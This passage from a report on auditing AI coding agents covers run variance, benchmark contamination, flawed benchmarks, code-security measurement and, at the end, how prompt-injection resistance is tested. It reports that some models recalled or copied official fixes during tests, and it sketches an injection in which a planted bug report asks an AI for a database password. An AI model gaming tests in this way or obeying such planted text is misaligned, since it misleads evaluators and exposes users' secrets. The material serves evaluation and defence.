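The corrected measure's name, "reliability@k", could cause a new misunderstanding. The measure is ordinary pass@k with the right n, so it still counts one success in k attempts as a pass. An agent that passes 3 of 8 runs has a reliability@5 of 0.98. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent works every time needs pass^k.

An agent can be consistently wrong, for example by confusing a voucher's start date with its expiry date in every run. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examines failures like this, in which a coding agent confidently repeats a mistake without any visible error. A majority vote among several runs won't remove such a mistake. Voting assumes that errors are independent, and the paper argues that this assumption doesn't hold for agents, because each step depends on the steps before it.

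### How many runs are enough?

Many published scores come from a single run per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable token. An advertised improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

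On a single task, results can vary more between identical runs than between products. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times with fixed settings, and scored the programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. For the median pairing, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095 on average. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A team would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing to tell them apart reliably.

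Making a few attempts still helped. Once runs that broke the task's data rules were rejected, keeping the best of three raised the typical result by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the pairings. Choosing a good patch takes far fewer runs than choosing a good agent, if there is a reliable way to compare the patches.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* found that repeating the whole benchmark would move a model's score by less than two points, while selecting different tasks could move it by three to five. But a stable overall score can hide large variation on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, yet its overall score was the most stable because good and bad runs cancelled out over 100 tasks. The shop has only one voucher bug, so good runs on other tasks can't make up for a bad one.

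The number of test runs should depend on the claim being tested. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five independent runs, so five clean runs are weak evidence that an agent is dependable. The chance of that agent passing every run falls below 5% only at 29 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing a power analysis before testing starts, to calculate how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size.

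### Failures that ordinary tests miss

Suppose the repaired voucher code looks up the expiry date in a database. If the database doesn't respond, the code catches the error, logs it and reports that the voucher is valid. All the tests pass because the database works whenever they run. This code lacks what *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) calls "failure truthfulness", which means that a program's output accurately reflects whether it has succeeded or failed.

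AIRA is a checklist of 15 such faults, and a scanner looks for 13 of them by static analysis (automated inspection of code without running it). Parris compared 955 files attributed to AI agents with 955 attributed to people, matched by programming language and file size. The scanner found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI group, 1.8 times the 0.242 in the human group. The difference appeared in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. It was clearest in code that suppresses errors, with 263 findings in the AI group and 185 in the human group. The human group had more findings for unsupervised background tasks, 96 against 80.

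The comparison is a reason to look for silent failures in AI-written code, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to AI. Parris did not match the files by type of software, and carrying on after an error is sometimes the right design. An earlier comparison of 600 files found a smaller excess, 1.32 times, and almost none in Python. Parris suspects that training rewards code that appears to work over code that stops with an error. Testing this would require comparing models before and after such training, which he leaves for later.

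The same study gives auditors reason to be cautious about using a language model as a judge. The scanner reported seven failed checks in one file and eight in another, but the model that Parris tried as a reviewer passed all of them. Nobody independently established which was right, so some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms. Disconnecting the database and seeing what the voucher code reports would test this directly.

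Invented package names are harder to catch by running the code. Installation fails if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has, as OWASP warns can happen, installation succeeds and the tests may pass. Many benchmarks can't reveal the problem. The tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for instance, run without internet access and with the necessary packages already installed, so a good score is no evidence that an agent picks real packages.

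An auditor can measure how often an agent names packages that don't exist by giving it tasks that call for new packages, listing every package it names and looking each one up in the public registry. The auditor can then calculate the share of names that don't exist and the share of those that recur when the request is repeated. Recurring names are more dangerous because an attacker can predict them. The auditor should record the date of the search, since someone may later register a missing name.

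Changing the wording of a request can also change the answer. Jiang and colleagues found an example while testing something else. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten small programming problems, eight times each, under two set-ups that differed only in the agent name given in the instructions. The model scored 0.988 on reliability@5 as "agent-x" and 0.793 as "claude-code". Because the measure is lenient, the lower score implies that on at least two problems, no more than two of the eight attempts passed. This was one small experiment, and they do not report which problems failed or why. The name may have changed the format of the answers rather than the quality of the code.

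Testing whether the wording of a task affects the result also requires repeated runs. If an agent solves a task half the time, two attempts with identical wording will disagree half the time, so a single changed result after rewording doesn't show that the wording mattered. The auditor could describe the voucher bug in several ways with the same meaning, run each version many times and compare the pass rates. If the rates differed by more than the variation within each version could explain, that would show that the wording matters.

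### Has the model seen the answers?

All these measurements are valid only if the model solves the tasks itself. It may not if the tasks or their solutions were in its training data, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks and solutions come from public repositories, which AI developers use for training.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question other models about each SWE-bench Verified task. GPT-5 had the task's description, official fix and tests, and spent 15 turns trying to elicit any memorized details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. All three tested models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's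 ID.

Such knowledge can help a model pass a test that would otherwise be unfair. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter.

Interrogation gives strong evidence when it succeeds, but it can detect only text that a model can recite. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) describes a subtler black-box method, based on how related text affects a model's predictions. Seeing similar documents first should improve the model's predictions on a document that is new to it, but is more likely to interfere if the model has memorised the document.

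The auditor needs a copy of the dataset in question and proceeds as follows:

1. Take a document and stop just before a chosen token.
2. Ask the model for the next token, and note whether it matches the document.
3. Put excerpts from three similar documents in front, and ask again.
4. Record +1 if the extra text turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if nothing changed.

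The contamination score is the share of changes that were for the worse, calculated as (1 − μ)/2, where μ is the average of the nonzero results. In an example with a small open model, extra text helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11 in a document from the training data, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a document the model had not seen, the extra text helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09.

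Only about a tenth of positions change, so testing every token would waste money. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document, favouring sequences of tokens that also occur in the similar documents. With 100 documents and two questions per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries.

On 11 open models with known training data, the method had an average AUC of 0.95, meaning that a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. Checking whether the model could continue a passage word for word scored only 0.73, which is another reason to be cautious about the similar test that Evertz and colleagues ran. The 0.95 may be somewhat too high, because the unseen texts were newer than the training data and could have differed in other ways.

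The method did not work on the commercial models an auditor would most want to check. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as a chat assistant instead of continuing the text, and gave the expected token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but datasets they had probably seen scored much like material from 2026. Lau and colleagues think strong models predict common text so well that extra context changes their predictions too little to measure. The method also requires writing the opening of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow. For now, an auditor with black-box access can sometimes prove contamination but can't rule it out, and is better off using unpublished tasks.

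### Where the main benchmarks stand

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. One reason was contamination, and the other was an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had requested. OpenAI picked these tasks because the model struggled with them, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set, which is still enough to obscure the differences between leading models.

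OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice too within months. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human judgment found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI had found contamination to be rarer and milder than in the older benchmark, so it was not the main complaint this time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. That is cheating during the test, not a fault in the training data.

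The replacements use tasks that experts write for the purpose.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500, from public Python projects | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty tests |
| SWE-Bench Pro (2025) | 731 in the public part, from real projects | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 because of faulty tasks |
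| DeepSWE (2026) | 113 original tasks in 91 repositories | In use, with four models between 71.4% and 72.3% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE (2026) | 100 original tasks, 76 of them private | In use, with a top score of 67.3% |

The same two models rank highest on DeepSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE, but the rankings differ further down. Among the seven models tested on both, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks third on DeepSWE and sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The benchmarks use different tasks, scoring and scaffolds, so the difference doesn't show that either ranking is wrong, but a buyer who relied on only one could reach the wrong conclusion about a cheaper model.

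Writing new tasks reduces contamination but doesn't eliminate it. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared their new tasks with almost 500,000 tasks from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. They also removed each project's later history from the test environment. But the repositories are public, so models have probably trained on the surrounding code, and the 24 published tasks will eventually enter training data too.

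Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. A leaderboard's publisher would have to disclose audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. An auditor could ask for the same four things before accepting a developer's benchmark score as evidence, and should also ask how many runs the score is based on.

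## Is the code secure?

Suppose the repaired voucher code rejects expired vouchers and passes every functional test, but copies whatever the customer types straight into a database query. An attacker could type text that changes the query and read other customers' orders. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, and it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. An auditor can look for it with static analysis or a security test, which runs the code and checks for one particular vulnerability. Neither method can show whether a flaw is an ordinary mistake or the result of tampering with the model. The two methods make different errors, so a percentage of "insecure code" means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

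### What a scanner misses

A static analyser checks code against a set of rules. One rule might look for queries assembled from pieces of text, which would catch the voucher flaw. Analysers take little enough compute to run on every patch, and researchers have used them from the start. *From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a much-quoted 2021 finding, that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable, came mostly from an analyser called CodeQL. But rules work less well when the flaw is a missing safeguard. If the voucher page doesn't limit attempts, a visitor can try a million codes in a row, and a rule may have nothing to match.

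In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) measured how often static analysis goes wrong. They had language models write programs for 899 small tasks, mostly in Python, each with functional and security tests. Of the 38,774 programs that worked, 14,495 (37%) failed a security test. Static analysers reported a flaw of the relevant type in 15% of the insecure programs, but also in 12% of the secure ones.

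An auditor learns very little from a scan with these error rates. At the same proportions, 1,000 working programs would include 374 insecure and 626 secure ones. The analysers would flag 56 of the insecure programs and 75 of the secure ones, so only 43% of the flagged programs would be insecure. Among the programs without a flag, 37% would still be insecure, about the same as before the scan. The analysers' accuracy may be somewhat better than this, because a flagged program that passed its security test can still contain a related flaw that the test didn't cover.

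Simple pattern matching also misses protections that are there. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (August 2026), a study from Vanta, which sells compliance software, checked AI-written programs against SOC 2, a standard for how service companies protect customers' data. SOC 2 sets objectives but leaves the technical means open, so the researchers wrote their own checklist of 12 to 15 items for each task. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote four programs: a cloud storage tool, a login service, a database configuration and a page for uploading personal documents. They wrote each program twice, once from a neutral request and once with a sentence about SOC 2 added. Claude Opus 5 later did the same, bringing the total to 24 programs.

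The researchers first scored the original 16 programs with text patterns, then had a person check every failed item. A language model graded the programs separately, without information about who wrote them or how they had scored. Of the 216 items, 157 passed under the text patterns, 169 passed after the person's check, and 172 passed under the model's grading. The patterns and the model gave different results on 27 items, and the patterns were stricter on 21 of them. One configuration kept backups for 30 days but set the number through a variable, so a pattern that looked for a literal number failed it. Another had a rule that rejected open access from the internet, but the text patterns flagged it as open access.

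The scorer also wrongly passed a configuration by Opus 5 that would delete a test database without keeping a final backup. It did so because the program calculated the dangerous setting from another value instead of writing it out. The researchers noticed only because they rechecked passed items for that model. They had not systematically rechecked passed items for the first 16 programs, so those may contain more false passes.

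The researchers also had to correct the checklist. It originally listed four insecure acts, such as storing passwords in plain text. The scorer raised ten alarms, all false, so the first 16 programs seemed free of insecure acts. The researchers doubted this, added five more types and rescored the same files. They found three serious flaws in two of the upload programs. One program exposed a debugging console that could let a visitor run code on the server, and both let anyone download other people's documents. An auditor who reports finding no insecure code should therefore publish the list of what the audit checked for.

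### What a security test misses

A security test of the voucher page could submit a voucher code containing database commands and check that the shop treats it as ordinary text. The result depends on what the program does, regardless of how it is written. But whoever writes the test has to know about the vulnerability, and a pass rules out only the attacks it includes. A test can also be too strict and reject a secure solution because it differs from the one the test writer had in mind.

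Even good tests can lead to a wrong verdict if the scoring is careless. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, ranks coding agents in its Agent Security League. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the company had to correct the ranking in June 2026 because its scoring program had counted how many tests failed without checking which ones. For a task from Pillow, an image library, the program allowed three failures. It therefore classed one patch as secure even though the patch had failed two tests, including the task's only security test. It also classed some patches as insecure although they had passed the security tests.

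Both methods usually end in a count of insecure programs, which gives a minor information leak the same weight as a stolen database. Vallez and colleagues propose a score that takes severity into account. For a request x with N reworded versions, it is

PE(x) = max(0, log₂[ (1/(N+1)) Σ 2^S(y) · P(y) · R(y) ])

The sum covers the original request and its N rewordings. For each wording y, S(y) is the severity of the flaw on a common scale from 0 to 10, P(y) is the share of valid answers that contain the flaw, and R(y) reflects how likely people are to use that wording. For a single wording with R = 1, a flaw of severity 9 that appears in a tenth of answers scores log₂(512 × 0.1), or about 5.7, while a flaw of severity 5 that appears in every answer scores 5.0.

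Weighting flaws by severity can reverse a ranking. Among seven open models, CodeLlama 70B had the largest share of vulnerable answers (32%) but the best overall score, because many of its flaws belonged to the least severe type in the study. The severity values are averages for each type of flaw because nobody knows where a short piece of test code would run, and a flaw that is harmless in a school project may be serious in a web shop.

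### SusVibes: features that people first got wrong

*SusVibes* is the most thorough published benchmark of whether coding agents write secure code in real projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026) at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want in plain language and accepting the result with little review. In each of the 186 tasks, the agent is asked to build a feature that human programmers once implemented insecurely and later repaired.

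One task comes from aiohttp-session, a Python library that keeps visitors logged in to a website. Its programmers had written code that restored a visitor's session from a cookie without checking whether the session had expired. Zhao and colleagues turned repairs like this one into tasks as follows:

1. They searched public records for changes that repaired a known vulnerability and also changed the project's tests. The tests added with the repair became candidate security tests.
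2. They went back to the version just before the repair. An AI agent deleted the code for the whole feature, so that the gap would not reveal where the flaw had been.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature, based on the deleted code and without mentioning security.
4. A third agent checked that the request justified every line of the repaired version. If it didn't, the process started again with a larger deletion.
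5. They ran the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

Five software engineers then reviewed the security tests for the 200 remaining tasks. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original programmers' solution and another 44% might reject some secure alternatives. The engineers revised tests and checked them again, which left 186 tasks. The first preprint used 200 tasks, so its figures differ from the final figures given here.

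The tasks cover 79 CWE types in 100 Python projects. They are much larger than those in most earlier security benchmarks, with an average of 236,000 lines of existing code and a reference solution that changes 175 lines. They are also a narrow selection. Zhao and colleagues started with more than 20,000 repair records, and only about 450 involved a recent enough version of Python and a change to the tests. Flaws that nobody has discovered, or that a project fixed without a test, can't appear in the benchmark.

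Zhao and colleagues tested four models in each of three scaffolds (Claude Code and the open-source SWE-Agent and OpenHands), for a total of 12 settings. Each agent had one attempt per task, with up to 200 steps, and every prompt included a general reminder to follow good security practice. In the table, the first number is the percentage of tasks with a working solution, and the second is the percentage with a working solution that was also secure.

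| Scaffold | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 |

The best-known result is for Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-Agent, which produced working solutions for 106 of 186 tasks (57.0%). Of those solutions, 79.3% failed a security test. The agent solved 22 tasks securely, or 11.8% of the total. Another 45.2% of tasks had solutions that worked but were insecure, and the remaining 43% had no working solution.

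Gemini 3 Pro with SWE-Agent had the highest secure score, 12.9%. It solved far fewer tasks but solved more of them securely. To separate security from the ability to solve tasks, Zhao and colleagues compared the models only on tasks that all four had solved. On those tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 22.0% of Kimi K2's, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. The comparison is fair but rests on few tasks, because the shared set can't be larger than the 24 to 37 tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved, depending on the scaffold.

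The insecure solutions look reasonable. In the session task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code read both the session's creation time and its maximum age but never compared them, so a stolen cookie would keep working after it should have expired. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a password check for Django that returned early in some cases, and the difference in response time could reveal which usernames exist. Claude also wrote code for Wagtail, a system for editing websites, that put links into pages without checking their type, which would let a malicious editor run code in an administrator's browser. These flaws differ greatly in severity, but each counts as one failure.

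Results were worse for larger changes. With SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working and secure code for 15.4% of the tasks whose reference solution changed a single file, but for only 3.0% of the tasks whose solution changed more than two files.

### SecureVibeBench and the Endor Labs ranking

The SusVibes tasks are all in Python, which manages memory automatically. C and C++ programs manage their own memory, which exposes them to further kinds of flaws. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that searches open-source software for bugs by fuzzing. Each task recreates the situation in which a programmer introduced a vulnerability. The benchmark runs functional tests and uses both static analysis and tests that run the code to look for flaws. The best agent produced correct and secure solutions for 23.8%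 of the tasks.

This is about twice the best score on SusVibes, but it doesn't show that agents write safer C than Python, because the two benchmarks differ in their models, projects and detection methods. On both benchmarks, agents that could solve many programming tasks in 2025 solved only a minority of these tasks securely.

The models in both studies are now old. The newest results come from Endor Labs, which runs commercial agents on a 200-task version of SusVibes. The company has a commercial interest in low scores, because its leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, advertises a product that is supposed to give coding agents the security knowledge they lack. Endor Labs also connects its products to an OpenAI security programme while ranking OpenAI's models against their competitors. The academic studies have some outside ties as well. Zhao and colleagues received partial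 funding from HydroX AI, which employs one of them, and free use of Gemini from Google. Two of the SPLASH researchers work at Cisco.

Several facts still support Endor's figures. The company took the tasks from academic researchers and says it first repeated some of the original experiments, with matching results. It scored Claude 4 Sonnet in Claude Code at 45.3% functional and 6.1% secure, close to the 41.4% and 5.9% in the final SusVibes paper. It also disclosed its own scoring errors, although correcting them lowered the secure score of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5%.

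*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) explains two further adjustments that Endor makes. Endor excludes tasks whose tests require details that no one could reasonably guess, so the percentages are based on 179 tasks. It also looks for solutions that the agent copied or recalled from training, a form of contamination. Typical evidence is a long comment that matches the official fix word for word. A language model makes the final judgment, and a confirmed case counts as a failure.

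Whether recalled solutions count can change which model ranks first. With them, Claude Opus 5 had a secure score of 46.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 had 41.3%. Without them, Opus 5 fell to 32.4% and Fable 5.1 to 37.4%. For a customer, a recalled repair is as secure as any other. But there is no published repair to recall for the web shop's own voucher code, so the lower scores are a better guide to what the shop can expect.

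In November 2026, Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code. According to *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, 64.8% of the model's solutions worked and 36.9% both worked and were secure, after the company removed 63 solutions because the model had recalled the official fix. Fable 5.2 was 72% cheaper to run than Fable 5.1, but the company concluded that it was no more secure.

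That conclusion depends on how the removed solutions are counted. Of the Fable 5.2 solutions that still counted as working, 57% were secure, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. If the model had been forced to write the 63 removed solutions itself, some would probably have been secure too. But the removal also changed the mix of tasks, and the remaining ones may have been easier to solve securely. The result therefore doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 writes more secure code than Fable 5.1.

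### Why the percentages are so far apart

The share of a model's working programs found to be insecure depends heavily on the test, so it can't be read as the chance that the voucher patch is insecure. For Claude Opus 5, Rahman and colleagues found that 6% were insecure, while Endor found 56%. Rahman and colleagues gave the model 80 tasks, most of them from a benchmark in which a typical solution is about ten lines long. Endor's tasks required adding a feature to a large project, where the necessary protection may depend on code in another file. A human programmer also made a security mistake in every SusVibes task, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample of programming work.

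The scaffold also affects how secure the code is. Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and in Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent. The secure score was 29% in Cursor, about 10 points higher than in Claude Code. Endor Labs attributes most of the difference to better patches and little of it to extra time.

Security figures can also be confusing because they use different denominators. Fable 5.1 has a secure score of 37%, while 57% of its working patches are insecure, and both figures come from the same results. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, written for Endor, reports that 156 patches passed the functional tests and 67 of those also passed the security tests. The secure score divides 67 by all 179 tasks. Dividing 67 by the 156 working patches instead shows that 43% of them are secure and 57% are not. This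 second calculation is more useful to a team that already runs functional tests and wants to know how much risk remains in the patches that pass.

### Do newer models write safer code?

Endor's results for Claude models in Claude Code are the closest to a consistent series, because they all use the same scaffold, though its version changes. The table lists the models in order of release, and the last column is the secure score divided by the functional score.

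| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 56.9% |

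The secure share of working patches roughly tripled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. Before that, newer models had mainly improved at writing code that worked. Opus 4.6 solved many more tasks than Claude 4 Sonnet, but its working patches were no more likely to be secure. Early in 2026, Endor Labs fairly concluded that functional correctness had improved dramatically and security had not. The comparison with Claude 4 Sonnet is a little uneven because Endor did not check that model's solutions for recall, but such a check could hardly have raised its score.

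OpenAI's models also improved. Haynes reports that, in OpenAI's Codex, 29.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working patches were secure, compared with 41.5% of GPT-6 Astra's. He notes that GPT-6 Astra scored within 1.4 points of Fable 5.1 and suspects that the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in any one model. Two similar scores are weak evidence of a common limit, and Fable 5.2's higher share, if confirmed, would be evidence against one.

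Newer models don't always write more secure code. In the SusVibes study, Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-Agent, but averaged over the three scaffolds, it was less secure on the tasks that all the models had solved. Vallez and colleagues reran 17 of the Python tasks from the 2021 Copilot study on open models. The newer Qwen3-Coder wrote vulnerable code in 18.2% of its valid answers, compared with 11.5% for the instruction-tuned version of the older Qwen2.5-Coder. They concluded that the security of open coding models had barely changed in three years. Their November 2025 paper relies on static analysis of short completions, so it doesn't contradict the later gains of commercial agents.

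### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of extra advice on Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-Agent. In the first, the agent had to pick the relevant CWE types from a list before it started to program. In the second, the researchers told it which type of flaw the task was prone to, a hint that real users could give only if they already knew the risk.

| Advice | Working | Working and secure |
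|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent chooses the likely flaws | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the flaw | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even the exact hint added only six secure solutions among 186 tasks. When the agent chose the types of flaw itself, it produced five more secure solutions but 13 fewer working ones. Some solutions that had been both correct and secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent focused on security and neglected other requirements. It chose about seven types of flaw per task and still often missed the right one. Each setting ran once, so differences of a few tasks could partly be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether the general reminder helped, because every run included it.

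In the SOC 2 study, by contrast, programs written from neutral requests met between 47% and 88% of the checklist items. With one more sentence in the request, describing the data as sensitive and the program as subject to SOC 2, every program met at least 86%. The study's summary reports gains of 23 to 50 percentage points but omits smaller ones, such as the average gain of only 4 points for the first two models on the login service.

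The benefit was greatest where a protection was easy to add but unnecessary for the task. A program can store files in Amazon's cloud without keeping an access log, and the models added one only when the request gave them a reason to. The sentence didn't make them add a second login step, which the researchers believe a team has to request by name. Part of the measured gain arose only because the checklist gave no credit for Amazon's default protections, such as the encryption it has applied to new storage since 2023. Counting these defaults raises the lowest neutral score from 47% to 60%.

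The two studies probably disagree mostly because they measured different things. The SOC 2 checklist covers well-known protections in small new programs, and naming the standard in the prompt is close to asking for the items on the list. Each SusVibes task involves a specific security risk in a large existing project, and knowing the type of flaw doesn't reveal where it is. The SOC 2 study also checked only whether protections appeared in the code, without running it to see whether they worked. It used one program per combination and models from a single company. The web shop should still add a sentence about security to its prompt because doing so takes almost no effort, but it can't assume the patch is secure just because it asked for security.

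### Can a model check its own code?

If nobody knows which working patches are secure, someone has to check them all. Haynes estimates that human review of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches would cost $7,800, at half an hour per patch and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for running the agent. The time and wage are his assumptions, and his employer sells tools for this kind of review, but the cost of human review explains the interest in having models do it.

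A model can often recognise a flaw that it has just written. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a model that stores passwords in a weak form and identifies the mistake when asked to review the code. Their method, SPLASH, uses this ability in an unusual way. An auditor model sees the finished program under two instructions, one to review it for security and one to review it for style. Both tell it to repeat the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. SPLASH doesn't let the model write a review. It calculates how probable each token of the existing program would be under each instruction, and takes the difference:

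d = log p(token | style review) − log p(token | security review)

A large positive value means that the security reviewer would probably have written something else at that point. In one program, the style review gave a token next to a dangerous command a probability of 51%, and the security review gave it less than 1%, so d was above 3.9 in natural logarithms. SPLASH adds up the positive values in each statement, and the statement with the highest total is the most likely place for a flaw. Among several programs for the same task, SPLASH selects the one whose worst statement has the lowest total. The subtraction removes tokens that a reviewer would change for stylistic reasons. SPLASH can also reveal a missing check, because the security reviewer would have started writing the check just before the next line.

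Rahman and colleagues tested this on groups of up to six working programs that one model had written for the same task. Each group contained at least one secure and one insecure program.

| Method of choosing | Secure program chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.0% |
| Static analysis | 55.7% |
| The model's confidence while writing | 64.7% |
| SPLASH, with each model auditing its own code | 67.5% |
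| SPLASH, with one 32-billion-parameter auditor | 74.3% |
| Asking the same auditor "vulnerable, yes or no?" | 74.2% |

Models can therefore judge their own code better than chance, but a capable separate reviewer does better. The smallest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than chance when it audited itself. The calculation was also no better than a plain yes-or-no question for choosing a program, but it has the advantage of pointing to a place in the code. SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of cases, compared with 9% for a random order. But Rahman and colleagues could label the vulnerable statement only where a static analyser had also found it, so the 58% covers the flaws that are easiest to locate. It is less certain how well SPLASH finds flaws that analysers miss.

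On a smaller sample, a stronger reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the secure program in 68% of groups. SPLASH did so in 77%, but the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding the vulnerable statement, ranking it first in 70% of cases, compared with 54% for SPLASH.

Choosing among programs helps only if one of them is secure. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other working program the same model wrote for that task at the same settings was also insecure. The type of task explained 57% of the variation in whether working code was insecure, while the choice of model explained only 6%. Running the agent six times on the voucher bug and keeping the best patch may therefore produce six patches with the same flaw. An auditor should report how often a reviewer catches the flaw when all the candidates have it, which can't be measured from these groups.

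### How would people do on the same tasks?

No published result fairly compares the security of code written by agents and by people. The human programmers' first attempts at the SusVibes features would score 100% for function and 0% for security, because Zhao and colleagues selected features that people had implemented in a working but insecure way. An agent that solves 37% of the tasks securely has avoided some of the mistakes those programmers made. It may also make mistakes where they made none, but the benchmark contains no tasks that people first implemented securely.

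*SecureVibeBench* aims for a fairer comparison by starting the agent at the point where a programmer introduced the flaw, with the same surrounding code. But the selection problem remains, since every task still comes from a case where a programmer failed. The programmers may also have worked under deadlines or without a security reminder, which the SusVibes agents always had.

The SOC 2 study cites an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but believed their code was more secure. It also cites another in which the effect in C was smaller. Both experiments compared people with and without help from early assistants, so they don't show how a person compares with a current agent working alone. A direct test would give programmers and agents the same features to build, with the same instructions and time limit, and run the same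 hidden security tests on both groups' code. The features would be chosen without regard to who had failed at them before.

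## How is resistance to prompt injection tested?

An agent that normally writes secure code may still do harm if it follows an attacker's instructions. Suppose a stranger files a bug report about the web shop's vouchers and adds a sentence asking any AI that reads it for the shop's database password. The prompt injection succeeds if the agent sends the password, even if it also fixes the vouchers. Auditors test for this by planting such instructions and counting how often the agent follows them. The count depends heavily on who writes the instructions, how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are running.

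### Why a coding agent is exposed

The developer's request and the stranger's bug report reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, divide this text into two parts. D is everything the developer wrote, and U is everything from sources the developer doesn't control, such as imported files, pasted snippets and the output of other tools. The model draws its answer from

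π( · | D ∪ U)

where π gives the probability of each possible answer. The model receives only the combined text, without a dependable record of who wrote which line.

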